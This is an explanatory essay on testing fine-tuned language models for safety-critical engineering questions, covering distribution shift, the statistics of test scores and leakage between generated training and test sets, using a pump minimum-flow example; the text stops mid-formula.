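# Testing fine-tuned language models on safety-critical engineering questions

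## How the models are made, and how a question can fall outside their training

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a large, general body of text. Engineers who want it to answer questions about reactors, aircraft repairs or fire protection often train it again on a much smaller set of examples from their own field. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before it is called the base model. Few technical fields have thousands of ready-made questions with answers, so another language model usually generates them from manuals, standards and handbooks. The engineers then test the fine-tuned model, most often on generated questions that they kept out of training.

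### Why organisations train their own

The best-known models run on their vendors' servers, which is an obstacle for many engineering organisations. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, point out that utilities and national laboratories routinely work under rules against sending plant-related text to outside servers. Many also need a system that runs without a network connection. Regulators want to inspect a decision aid's weights (the numbers that determine its output), its training data and its document index in one place. A closed commercial model does not meet these requirements, however accurate it is.

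*Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) describes the American quality-assurance rules for safety-critical nuclear software, which require a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of the software's logic. An inspector can have a model's weights and still not learn why it gave a particular answer. Lee sees this as a main reason why nuclear plants have largely kept AI to non-safety roles.

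Confidentiality can lead an organisation to build its own model from scratch. At the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation, Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, built a small model from a single reactor textbook, on a single graphics card. The model learned nuclear vocabulary, but its sentences were not always coherent. Most teams therefore start from a capable base model whose weights anyone can download. With firms that cannot afford large servers in mind, Bogachov and Zhao (2025), in *A Lightweight Multi-Expert Generative Language Model System*, adapted small models to a Cessna structural repair manual on one consumer graphics card.

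### From a manual page to a test score

Take an invented passage from a plant manual. It concerns a centrifugal cooling pump, which overheats if it runs while no water passes through it:

> The minimum flow for an injection pump is 12 per cent of its design flow. Below that flow, the minimum-flow line opens and returns water to the storage tank. If the line fails to open, stop the pump within three minutes.

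The passage comes from splitting the manual into pieces. Lee cut reactor documents into pieces of about 800 characters, while Bogachov and Zhao split their manual at its own subsections. The method affects the questions generated. In *Think Less, Label Better* (2025), a telecommunications project, evenly sized pieces gave a data generation ratio of 49.3%, against 25.4% for pieces cut by meaning, but the resulting questions were somewhat more alike. A cut can also separate a rule from its exception. If the next paragraph of the invented manual exempts one pump from the three-minute limit, a model that reads only the passage above will write an answer that omits the exemption.

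Next, the generator model turns the passage into question-answer pairs. The questions might cover the minimum flow of an injection pump (12 per cent of design flow), the flow at which the line opens (below 12 per cent), and what to do if the line stays shut (stop the pump within three minutes). Lee used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 1,304 such pairs about boiling water reactors, instructing it to use only the supplied text and to record each pair's source file. In another Ontario Power Generation project, described in *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Industry* (2025), Anwar, Lau and colleagues gave the generator both the passage and a summary of its key information, so that an answer could draw on scattered details.

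Short question-and-answer pairs still lose context. Two of the sample answers in Anwar and colleagues' paper concern the loss of a plant's Class II electrical supply. One is that the reactor will shut down immediately, and the other is that Class III sources take over and supply continues. Both can be true if one concerns the whole supply and the other a single distribution point, but a model trained on the pairs has to infer this without the source page.

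The next step is to filter the question-and-answer pairs. *FineInstructions* (2026), a project on general text, uses a small judge model to grade each pair from 1 to 5 and discards everything below 4, which in practice removes malformed questions and answers with no basis in the source document. Anwar and colleagues measured how close each question was in meaning to its passage and set aside those that scored low for a person to read. Because these checks compare a pair with its passage, a pair that matches a wrong or outdated manual still passes.

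The engineers then set some pairs aside as a held-out split. Lee held out 20% of the pairs, drawn in proportion from every source document, so each document contributed to both the training and test sets. For the pump passage, the question about the minimum flow could be in the training set and the question about when the line opens in the test set, even though the answer to both is 12%.

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of the reference answer, given the question. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀, trains two much thinner matrices B and A, and adds their product to the original, giving W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

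Lee scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference. The score rose from 0.027 to 0.150. Average answer length fell from 71.4 words to 22.9 at the same time, so some of the gain may come from the model picking up the terse style of the reference answers. Lee states that BLEU does not capture factual accuracy. For example, the wrong answer "21 per cent of its design flow" would share most of its words with the right one.

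### Retrieval

The main alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. Engineers store the passages in a searchable index. When a question arrives, the system finds the few passages closest to it, by shared words or similar meaning, and gives them to the model with the question. If the manufacturer raises the pump's minimum flow, somebody replaces the page in the index and the next answer can use the new figure, whereas engineers would have to retrain a fine-tuned model.

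*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for companies that want answers about their own documents. It adds that retrieval moves the reliability problem to the search step, because a model that receives the wrong passage will quote it faithfully. This is an obvious risk when two plants have similar pumps with different limits.

One direct comparison favours retrieval over fine-tuning. *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model, the same model with retrieval, and a fine-tuned version on 200 expert-written questions about industrial 3D printing. Experts judged the retrieval answers more accurate than the base model's in 75.5% of cases, and the fine-tuned version's answers more accurate than the base model's in 5.6%. But the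 team fine-tuned on raw document text rather than question-answer pairs, a limitation they acknowledge, so the result provides little evidence about the procedure described above. The two methods can also be combined. Hwang and colleagues tested fine-tuned models with and without retrieval, and a variant whose training examples contained retrieved passages.

### Ways a question can differ from the training questions

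Distribution shift is a difference between the questions on which engineers trained or tested a model and those it meets in use. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the standard formal account. Let x be a question and y its correct answer. The joint distribution of the two factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

so either the questions can change, or the correct answers to them, or both. A change in the questions alone is covariate shift. For a change in the answers the names conflict. The 2022 review calls it label shift, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls it concept shift and reserves "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs. Plain descriptions are safer, and in engineering at least six cases are worth separating.

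| Form of shift | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | The training pairs cover pumps and valves; an engineer asks about hydrogen in the containment building | The questions |
| New document or plant | The pairs come from a plant where each pump has its own minimum-flow line; the question comes from a plant where two pumps share one | The questions, and sometimes the answers |
| Revised standard | A new edition of a pump-testing code adds a vibration limit that the old edition lacked | The questions, and some of the answers |
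| New question form | The pairs ask for the minimum flow; an operator reports a shut discharge valve and a hot pump casing and asks what is wrong | The questions |
| Changed mix | One training pair in twenty concerns an emergency; during a leak nearly every question does | How often each kind of question comes up |
| Changed correct answer | The question is still "What is the minimum flow?", but the manufacturer has raised the figure | The answers only |

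A new plant can change either the questions a model is asked or their right answers, depending on the wording. In *Bulletin 88-04* (1988), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that when two pumps run at low flow through a shared line, the stronger can stop all flow through the weaker, and it asked every reactor licensee to check for this. "Can both pumps stay on minimum flow?" may therefore have different right answers at two plants. If the operator names the plant, the question is new to the model. Otherwise, it is an old question whose answer has changed, and the text doesn't show the change.

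A model that has learned every relevant fact can still fail when a question takes a new form. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) sorts 57,750 engineering questions into seven kinds, including definition, calculation and troubleshooting, because a good average score can hide a weakness in one kind. Generated training sets may skew towards easier questions. Anwar and colleagues asked their generator to include multi-step diagnostic questions, but the five sample pairs in their paper require only facts or short explanations.

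A change in the mix of questions is easy to overlook because no single question need be new. Suppose a model answers 95% of routine questions correctly and 60% of emergency ones. If one question in twenty concerns an emergency, it scores about 93%. If half do, the same model scores 77.5%. Training data also tend to lack emergencies. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that some cases are too rare, expensive or dangerous to collect.

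The correct answer for minimum pump flow, the quantity in the invented passage, has changed in practice. Designers traditionally sized minimum-flow lines for 5% to 15% of a pump's design flow, because they considered only how much the water would heat up. By 1988 engineers understood that low flow also causes vibration and cavitation (the formation and collapse of vapour bubbles), and the NRC reported that some manufacturers advised 25% to more than 50% of best-efficiency flow for extended running. According to the NRC's *Issue 159*, the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania found cavitation damage in its service water pumps in 1986. After the bulletin, 29 pressurised water reactors alone reported 56 procedure changes and 38 design modifications. A model fine-tuned on manuals from before 1988 would give the old figure fluently, and a test built from the same manuals would mark it correct.

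Software also cannot catch such a change by watching the incoming questions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this for models that work on tables of data. The experiment left the inputs unchanged and swapped the correct labels. Accuracy collapsed, but a detector that looked only at the inputs raised alarms no more often than usual. The same mathematics applies to text. If the distribution of questions, p(x), stays fixed, the questions give no evidence that the correct answers to them, p(y | x), have changed, so someone has to keep track of the documents.

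Some errors have causes other than shift. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the domain in which a system is supposed to work from the part of that domain the model has learned. A self-driving car built for Europe may encounter a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its intended domain. It may encounter a rare European sign that hardly appears in its training images. Or it may misread a sign that the images covered well enough, because the model failed to learn it. The rare sign corresponds to a coverage gap, a topic in the target field that the fine-tuning data barely contain. It is harder to tell what a language model's training has missed, because the topic may have appeared in the base model's original training data, which outsiders often cannot check.

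### Which questions are safety-critical

A question is safety-critical if acting on a wrong answer could contribute to injury, loss of life or major damage. The stakes depend on what people do with the answer, and the question's wording can be a poor guide. For example, "What is the minimum flow of this pump?" matters more for safety than "What does 'neutron flux' mean?", although the second question sounds more nuclear. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-61* explains that after a small leak in a reactor's cooling circuit, injection pumps may run for some time before the pressure drops far enough for them to deliver water, and that the minimum-flow line keeps them cool until then. An operator who trusts too low a figure may lose a pump when the reactor needs it.

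In AI research, "safety" often refers to whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Tests of refusal do not cover the pump case, because the operator's request is legitimate, a refusal may itself do harm, and the dangerous reply is a wrong number given politely and confidently. Even ratings of whether technical answers are harmful can fail to show whether they are correct. In the study by Sagor and colleagues, experts rated 88.2% of the fine-tuned model's answers as non-harmful but only 8.5% as fit for real-world use.

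### From a test score to use in a plant

A test score is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. A plant manager needs to know what share of staff's questions the model will answer correctly, especially the safety-critical ones that the training material did not cover. To infer this from the test score, the manager has to assume that the reference answers are right and the grading catches wrong answers, that the model could not score by recalling a near-copy from training, that staff will ask questions like those in the test, and that the model does about as well on safety-critical questions as on the rest.

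The usual shortcut is to assume that training, test and operational data all come from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. The 2022 review of generalisation research notes that scores obtained under this condition have often failed to indicate good performance on the harder kinds of generalisation that people want from models. This finding concerns language processing in general, so evidence about fine-tuned engineering models is needed to show how far it holds for them, and for which kinds of question.

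## What statistics allow a test score to prove

A model's accuracy is always an average over some collection of questions. Sort the collection into types, and let w stand for the share of questions that belong to a type and a for the share of that type the model answers correctly. Then

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Changing only the mix of questions changes a model's score. A model that answers 97% of routine questions and 60% of emergency questions correctly scores 78.5% on an even mix and 95.2% on a test with 95 routine questions for every 5 emergency ones.

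A reader who sees only the total score can infer almost nothing about how the model did on the emergency questions. A model that answered every routine question correctly and only 3% of the emergency ones would also score 95.2% on that test, as would a model that got every emergency question right and 94.9% of the routine ones.

### Changing the mix after the test

If a team has labelled each question by type, it can measure accuracy on each type and weight the results by the share of each type it expects in use. The reweighted score is less precise. For example, if 50 of a test's 1,000 questions concern emergencies, the overall score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. If emergencies are expected to make up half of use, those 50 questions determine half of the reweighted score, and its margin of error is 6.8 points.

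No formula can correct a test score for a type of question that the test lacks. Reweighting multiplies each test question's score by its type's share of questions in use divided by its type's share of the test, so a missing type would require dividing by zero. Suppose a tenth of staff questions concern hydrogen in the containment building, the test has none of these, and the model scores 95% on everything else. Its accuracy on hydrogen questions could be from 0 to 100%, so its overall accuracy in use could be from 85.5% to 95.5%.

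Reweighting also assumes that questions of the same type are equally hard in the test and in the plant. A model's accuracy on "emergency" questions may differ between the two if the test questions are clearly worded and have one fact for an answer, while operators describe a noise and two odd gauge readings.

### How many questions a claim needs

Even a test with the right mix of questions is only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Over many repeated tests, 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. For 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%.

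*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider uncertainty intervals. In NIST's trial with 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to its *New Report*. A plant needs to know generalized accuracy, but an interval computed from pump questions applies only to pump questions.

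A language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, and averaging several attempts removes this part of the noise. In a case Miller works through, this removes up to two thirds of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Only adding questions reduces it, because repeating the same ones does not widen the test's coverage.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts the usual interval for tests with thousands of questions but shows that it is too narrow for the small, specialised tests that most engineering teams have. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 50 out of 50, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never err. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements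 the paper recommends, runs from 92.9% to 100% for the same score.

When a model makes no errors on a test of n independent questions, the rule of three puts its true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thus 300 questions without an error put the error rate below about 1%, and a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 requires about 3,000. With one wrong answer, the same claim requires roughly 4,700 questions, and with five it requires 10,500.

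These numbers are large compared with the sizes of the tests engineers run. Lee's held-out split of reactor questions had about 260 pairs. Even if an expert had graded every answer as correct, the result would have been compatible with an error rate of 1.1%.

The questions must also come from the conditions the claim covers. A test of 3,000 routine questions doesn't measure how a model performs in emergencies. If one question in twenty concerns an emergency, a team sampling at random needs about 60,000 questions to get 3,000 emergency ones, so it would do better to collect emergency questions directly.

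Grading errors further limit what a score can prove. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of wrong answers but also marks 2% of correct answers as wrong. If the tested model never errs, the measured error rate is 2.00%. If it errs once in 1,000 answers, the measured rate is 2.09%. Telling these two apart takes a very large test and very exact knowledge of the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a procedure in which the team estimates those rates on a small human-labelled set, then adjusts the passing threshold. Teams that skip such corrections can badly overstate their precision. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors which ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one of them concerned with safety.

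### Questions that share a document

All these formulas assume independent questions, and generated questions are rarely independent. If a model has misunderstood one manual, it will probably get several of that manual's questions wrong. Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two questions from one document are no more alike in outcome than two from different documents, and 1 if the model always gets a document's questions all right or all wrong. With m questions from each document, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

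design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a test has 1,000 questions, 20 from each of 50 documents, and results on questions from the same document have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The test is then only as precise as one with about 208 independent questions. For a score of 95%, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

The size of ρ depends on the material. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured 0.74 for school mathematics problems built from a common template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. In the example above, these values leave the equivalent of 66 and 568 independent questions, respectively. Ten rewordings of one pump limit probably behave like the template problems, and questions spread over a long handbook probably behave more like the repository tasks, but a team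 has to estimate ρ from its own results.

Drawing many questions from the same template can make a test score much less reliable. Qiu had a small model answer sets of 100 mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. With 10 templates, confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time.

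For questions that share a source, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions from the same source. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. But the method is reliable only with a good number of sources. Bowyer and colleagues found clustered intervals too narrow on small tests. In Qiu's data, a related method that resamples whole sources failed completely when all the questions came from a single repository, because one source gives no information about how sources differ. Qiu obtained much better intervals by estimating ρ from other results beforehand.

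Even if the model answers all 1,000 questions correctly, the rule of three still applies to the 50 documents. The model could make a mistake on up to 6% of the documents in use.

### Comparing two models

Teams often want to show that fine-tuning helped. Suppose the base model gets 400 of 500 questions right and the fine-tuned model 415, a gain of 3 points. Treated as two separate samples, the scores are too close to distinguish. But both models answered the same questions, and McNemar's test uses this. It ignores the questions on which the models agree. If b is the number that only the fine-tuned model gets right, and c the number that only the base model gets right, the test computes

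(b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Its statistic is the squared difference between the number of answers that fine-tuning corrected and the number it broke, divided by their sum. If only chance were at work, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty. If fine-tuning corrected 25 answers and broke 10, the statistic is 6.4 and the gain is unlikely to be luck. If it corrected 60 and broke 45, the gain is still 15 questions, but the statistic is 2.1, which chance could plausibly produce.

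Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions a test needs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that an unpaired comparison on a 164-question programming test can detect a difference of about 11 points, while pairing combined with averaging over several answers per question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. But in Miller's planning example, under reasonable assumptions, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

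A fine-tuned model can show a statistically significant gain on average and still get worse on some questions. In the first case above, it got 10 questions wrong that the base model had answered correctly. McNemar's test gives an error about an emergency limit the same weight as an error about a definition, so someone should read those 10 answers.

The comparison also covers only two particular sets of weights. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data gives a different model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports repeated fine-tuning of BERT, an early language model, on one task. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 2.24 points for the larger version and 0.80 for the smaller one. With a standard deviation of 2.24, two runs of the same procedure would typically differ by about 3 points,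 as much as the gain in the example. Current models may vary less, but a team can find out only by training several times.

Models with similar test scores can also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar material. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that performed alike on the standard test but very differently on material that required them to generalise. When a manual changes and the team retrains the model, the old test result applies only to the old weights. An equal score on the old test does not show that the new model handles unfamiliar questions as the old one did.

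### Weighting errors by their consequences

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. A team that cares about harm can instead score each error by severity and add up the scores. For example, on 1,000 questions, model A might make 40 errors, all trivial, while model B makes 20, of which 17 are trivial and 3 could destroy a pump. B is more accurate, at 98% against 96%. But if a trivial error scores 1 and an error that could destroy a pump scores 100, A's total is 40 and B's is 317.

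The weighted total is closer to what a plant manager wants to know, but the test measures it poorly because it depends heavily on a few rare errors. B's three dangerous errors are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 questions, which puts its total between about 80 and 890. A made no dangerous errors in 1,000 questions, but by the rule of three this is compatible with a long-run average of up to 3 per 1,000, which would add 300 to its total. On this evidence, either model could rank first.

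The weights come from engineering judgement, and different weights can reverse a ranking. It is safer to report dangerous errors separately, with their own confidence interval, and to test many more questions that can produce them.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. US guidance for civil airliners asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could establish about software in such roles. They showed that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and nobody has other grounds for confidence in it, the chance that it survives a further t hours is

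t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is one half. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion such hours first. The same reasoning gives nearly the same formula for questions. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, there is an even chance that the next 1,001 include an error. At 100 questions a day, the system would answer that many in about ten days.

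In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years on a single test machine and 114 years on 10,000 machines. Fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because the faults that remain are the ones that appear most rarely.

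Butler and Finelli allow one partial exception, which fits question answering. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. A system that receives one input a day, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need 1.32 years of testing to reach the same standard. Plant staff ask questions slowly and a model answers them quickly, so running time is no obstacle. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must decide whether each output is correct. For technical advice, this step takes the most work.

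Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that an assistant meets even this more modest figure requires it to answer 30,000 independent questions without an error. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, not counting the time to find 30,000 realistic questions.

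Standards have responded in different ways. The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method could confirm them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. NIST's newer guidance for language models has a narrower aim. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, acknowledges that automated tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

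### Whether other evidence can reduce the number

A team may need fewer test questions if the base model has a track record, the team has built similar systems before, or people will check the answers. Each of these can reduce the number of questions, but by very different amounts.

Prior evidence can replace an equivalent amount of testing. If earlier experience is worth 2,000 error-free questions, the 1-in-1,000 claim needs only 1,000 more instead of the full 3,000. The figure of 2,000 is hard to justify, because the experience comes from the base model, whose weights fine-tuning has since changed, and the new questions may be of another kind. A team's track record is even weaker evidence. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, ten successful projects out of ten give an eleventh a 92% chance of success, assuming that it resembles the others. They also show that, for an engineer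 to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours, the engineer must have believed almost exactly that before the test began.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing needed, but only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer 1% of questions wrongly and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together on only about 3 questions in 10,000. Testing each model on 300 questions would then seem to support a claim that would take 10,000 questions to support by direct testing. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, and a test of 300 questions cannot distinguish these cases at the level required. Butler and Finelli think this problem applies to redundant systems in general. They see very little chance of showing that such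 a system is reliable enough without measuring how often its parts fail together, which takes as much testing as the combined system would have needed.

Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

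Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The design-effect formula, applied to models instead of questions, gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about sentences like these, so the figures may be worse than they would be for engineering facts. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a technical subject. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not help, since *Correlated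 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Fine-tuning several models on the same manuals adds another cause of shared errors. If a manual gives an outdated minimum flow for a pump, all of the models will learn it.

Human checking is the best justification for using fewer test questions, because a team can measure how well it works. Suppose a model answers 300 questions without error, which supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If a reviewer catches at least 90% of wrong answers, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers will be wrong and go unnoticed. The team can test the reviewer by planting wrong answers among right ones. Catching all 29 of 29 planted errors supports the 90% figure with 95% confidence. This approach takes about 330 trials instead of 3,000, but the team runs two 5% risks of being misled instead of one.

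The saving holds only if the reviewer does as well at work as in the trial. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, and a reviewer who knows a trial is under way will check more carefully than one who has seen 500 correct answers in a row. A reviewer who consults the same outdated manual as the model will approve the outdated figure. If reviewers short of time in an emergency catch only 50% of errors, up to 1 answer in 200 will be wrong and go uncaught, even if the model makes no more errors than usual.

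Littlewood and Strigini instead favour designing the plant so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. An automatic trip that stops an overheating pump limits the damage from a wrong answer about minimum flow, and engineers can test the trip without using the model.

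## Tests drawn from the same generated questions as the training data

The usual test uses held-out questions from the same pool as the training data. It takes almost no extra work, because the generator model has already written the questions and their reference answers. Fine-tuned models usually score higher on it than their base models. How well this gain predicts performance on questions that the training material did not cover depends on how the team divided the pool and which questions the generator wrote.

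### Five engineering studies

Teams in several fields have published such tests. *FireSeek-Sci* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a standard handbook of fire protection engineering. *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (Slavchev, Keller and colleagues, 2026) used a textbook on electrical grids. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) used Canada's national building code, and *AviationLLM* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used theory courses and regulations for aviation staff. *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model to help assessors check railway software against a safety standard.

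| Study | Who wrote the pairs | Training and test sets | How the team chose the test set | Score before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-4, with expert review | 5,707 and 1,007 pairs | At random, after rewording each question twice | BLEU (0 to 100): 5.4, then 41.0 |
| Slavchev and colleagues | GPT-4o | Total not stated; 10% for testing | At random | BERTScore: 0.77 after; none given for before |
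| Aqib and colleagues | InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads page images | 991 and 445 pairs | Not stated | Word overlap (0 to 1): 0.326, then 0.517 |
| Wan and colleagues | Human experts | 9,740 pairs in all; 500 comparisons | A random sample; not stated whether they kept it out of training | None given for before |
| Bolton and colleagues | Questions from standards and internal guidance, answers by GPT-4o | 465 questions and 11 projects; 56 questions and 1 project | By question and by project | Expert rating (0 to 10): 6.50, then 6.98 |

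The fire-safety split was the most likely to put near-copies of training questions in the test set. GPT-4 wrote up to 25 question-answer pairs for each of the handbook's 90 chapters, copying the answers from the text, and 2,238 pairs passed expert review. The team then reworded every question twice without changing the answers, shuffled all 6,714 pairs and held out 15% for testing. With random shuffling, about 98% of the test questions would have at least one other version in the training set, with an identical answer.

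Ding and colleagues checked whether the rewordings had inflated the scores. They trained the same base model on the set without rewordings, and it scored 40.75 on BLEU instead of 41.03. The other scores also differed by less than 0.3 points, so the rewordings seem to explain little of the gain. The check does not measure how much the model gained from other questions about the same pages. They do not describe the split they used for it, and a random split would again put pairs from nearly every chapter in both the training and test data.

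In the building-code test, the model receives the relevant passage with the question, so it has to find and phrase the answer but doesn't need to recall the code. In 1,354 of the 1,436 pairs, the answer overlaps with the passage by more than half. A capable model can answer such questions without fine-tuning. Mistral Small, the largest of the six models that Aqib and colleagues tried, scored 0.648 before fine-tuning, higher than any of the smaller models scored after it. Fine-tuning raised Mistral Small's score by 0.04, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the table. Much of the smaller model's gain may come from learning to copy the right sentence and then stop.

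Slavchev and colleagues report two scores for their fine-tuned model but none for the base model, so a reader can't tell what fine-tuning achieved. The first is a BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of an answer's words with those of the reference. The second is a perplexity of 7.16 on held-out answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for the next piece of text, so lower is better. The loss at the end of training, about 1.9, corresponds to a perplexity of 6.7, so the model predicted the held-out answers almost as well as the ones it had trained on. It may have learned something general about the subject, or the two sets may have been very alike. Slavchev and colleagues acknowledge that both sets came from the same source.

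Wan and colleagues trained a model on their aviation dataset and then tested it on a random sample of the same dataset. If they did not remove the sample from the training data first, the test measures how well the model recalls questions it was trained on.

Bolton and colleagues used the strictest split. They wrote 577 questions, mostly by rewording requirements from railway software standards, and collected 9,220 pages of documents from 13 real projects. They kept the 56 test questions and the whole test project out of training. A safety assessor rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and the average rating rose by 0.48 points out of 10. Bolton and colleagues don't report how much the change varied between questions. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the average gain would have a margin of error of 0.52 points, slightly more than the gain itself.

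The same model did far better on an automatic check. During training, its loss on a separate validation set fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, in step with the training loss, and the authors took this as a sign that the model generalised well. But loss measures how well the model predicts the wording of GPT-4o's answers, which all follow a prescribed structure of reasoning, quotations and summary. A model can lower its loss by learning that structure without its conclusions becoming much more accurate.

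Sagor and colleagues used a similar internal check in their 3D-printing study, deciding when to stop training based on validation loss. Experts still seldom found the fine-tuned model's answers more accurate than the base model's. The team trained on raw text rather than generated questions, but the result shows that a check on held-out data can miss a failure that experts notice.

The gains in the table can't be ranked because the teams used different measures and base models. No team tested the same model under two kinds of split, which would have shown directly how much the split contributes to the gain.

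### Two questions from one passage

Suppose the generator writes three questions about the invented pump passage from the first section:

1. What is the minimum flow of an injection pump? (12% of design flow)
2. At what flow does the minimum-flow line open? (Below 12%)
3. How long may the pump run if the line fails to open? (Three minutes)

If question 1 is in the training set and question 2 is in the test set, the model can reuse the 12% figure without knowing what the line is for. But if questions 1 and 2 are in the training set and question 3 is in the test set, no training pair mentions three minutes. Unless the base model already knows this plant's limit, it will have to guess, and five or ten minutes would sound just as plausible.

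With a random split, the answers to some test questions appear elsewhere in the training pairs and the answers to others don't, and the score averages over both. Here, the question the model can't answer is also the most dangerous one to get wrong.

Nearly every test question will have a companion from its own passage in the training set. If the generator writes k pairs per passage and the team holds out a share h of all pairs at random, the chance of at least one such companion is about

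1 − hᵏ⁻¹

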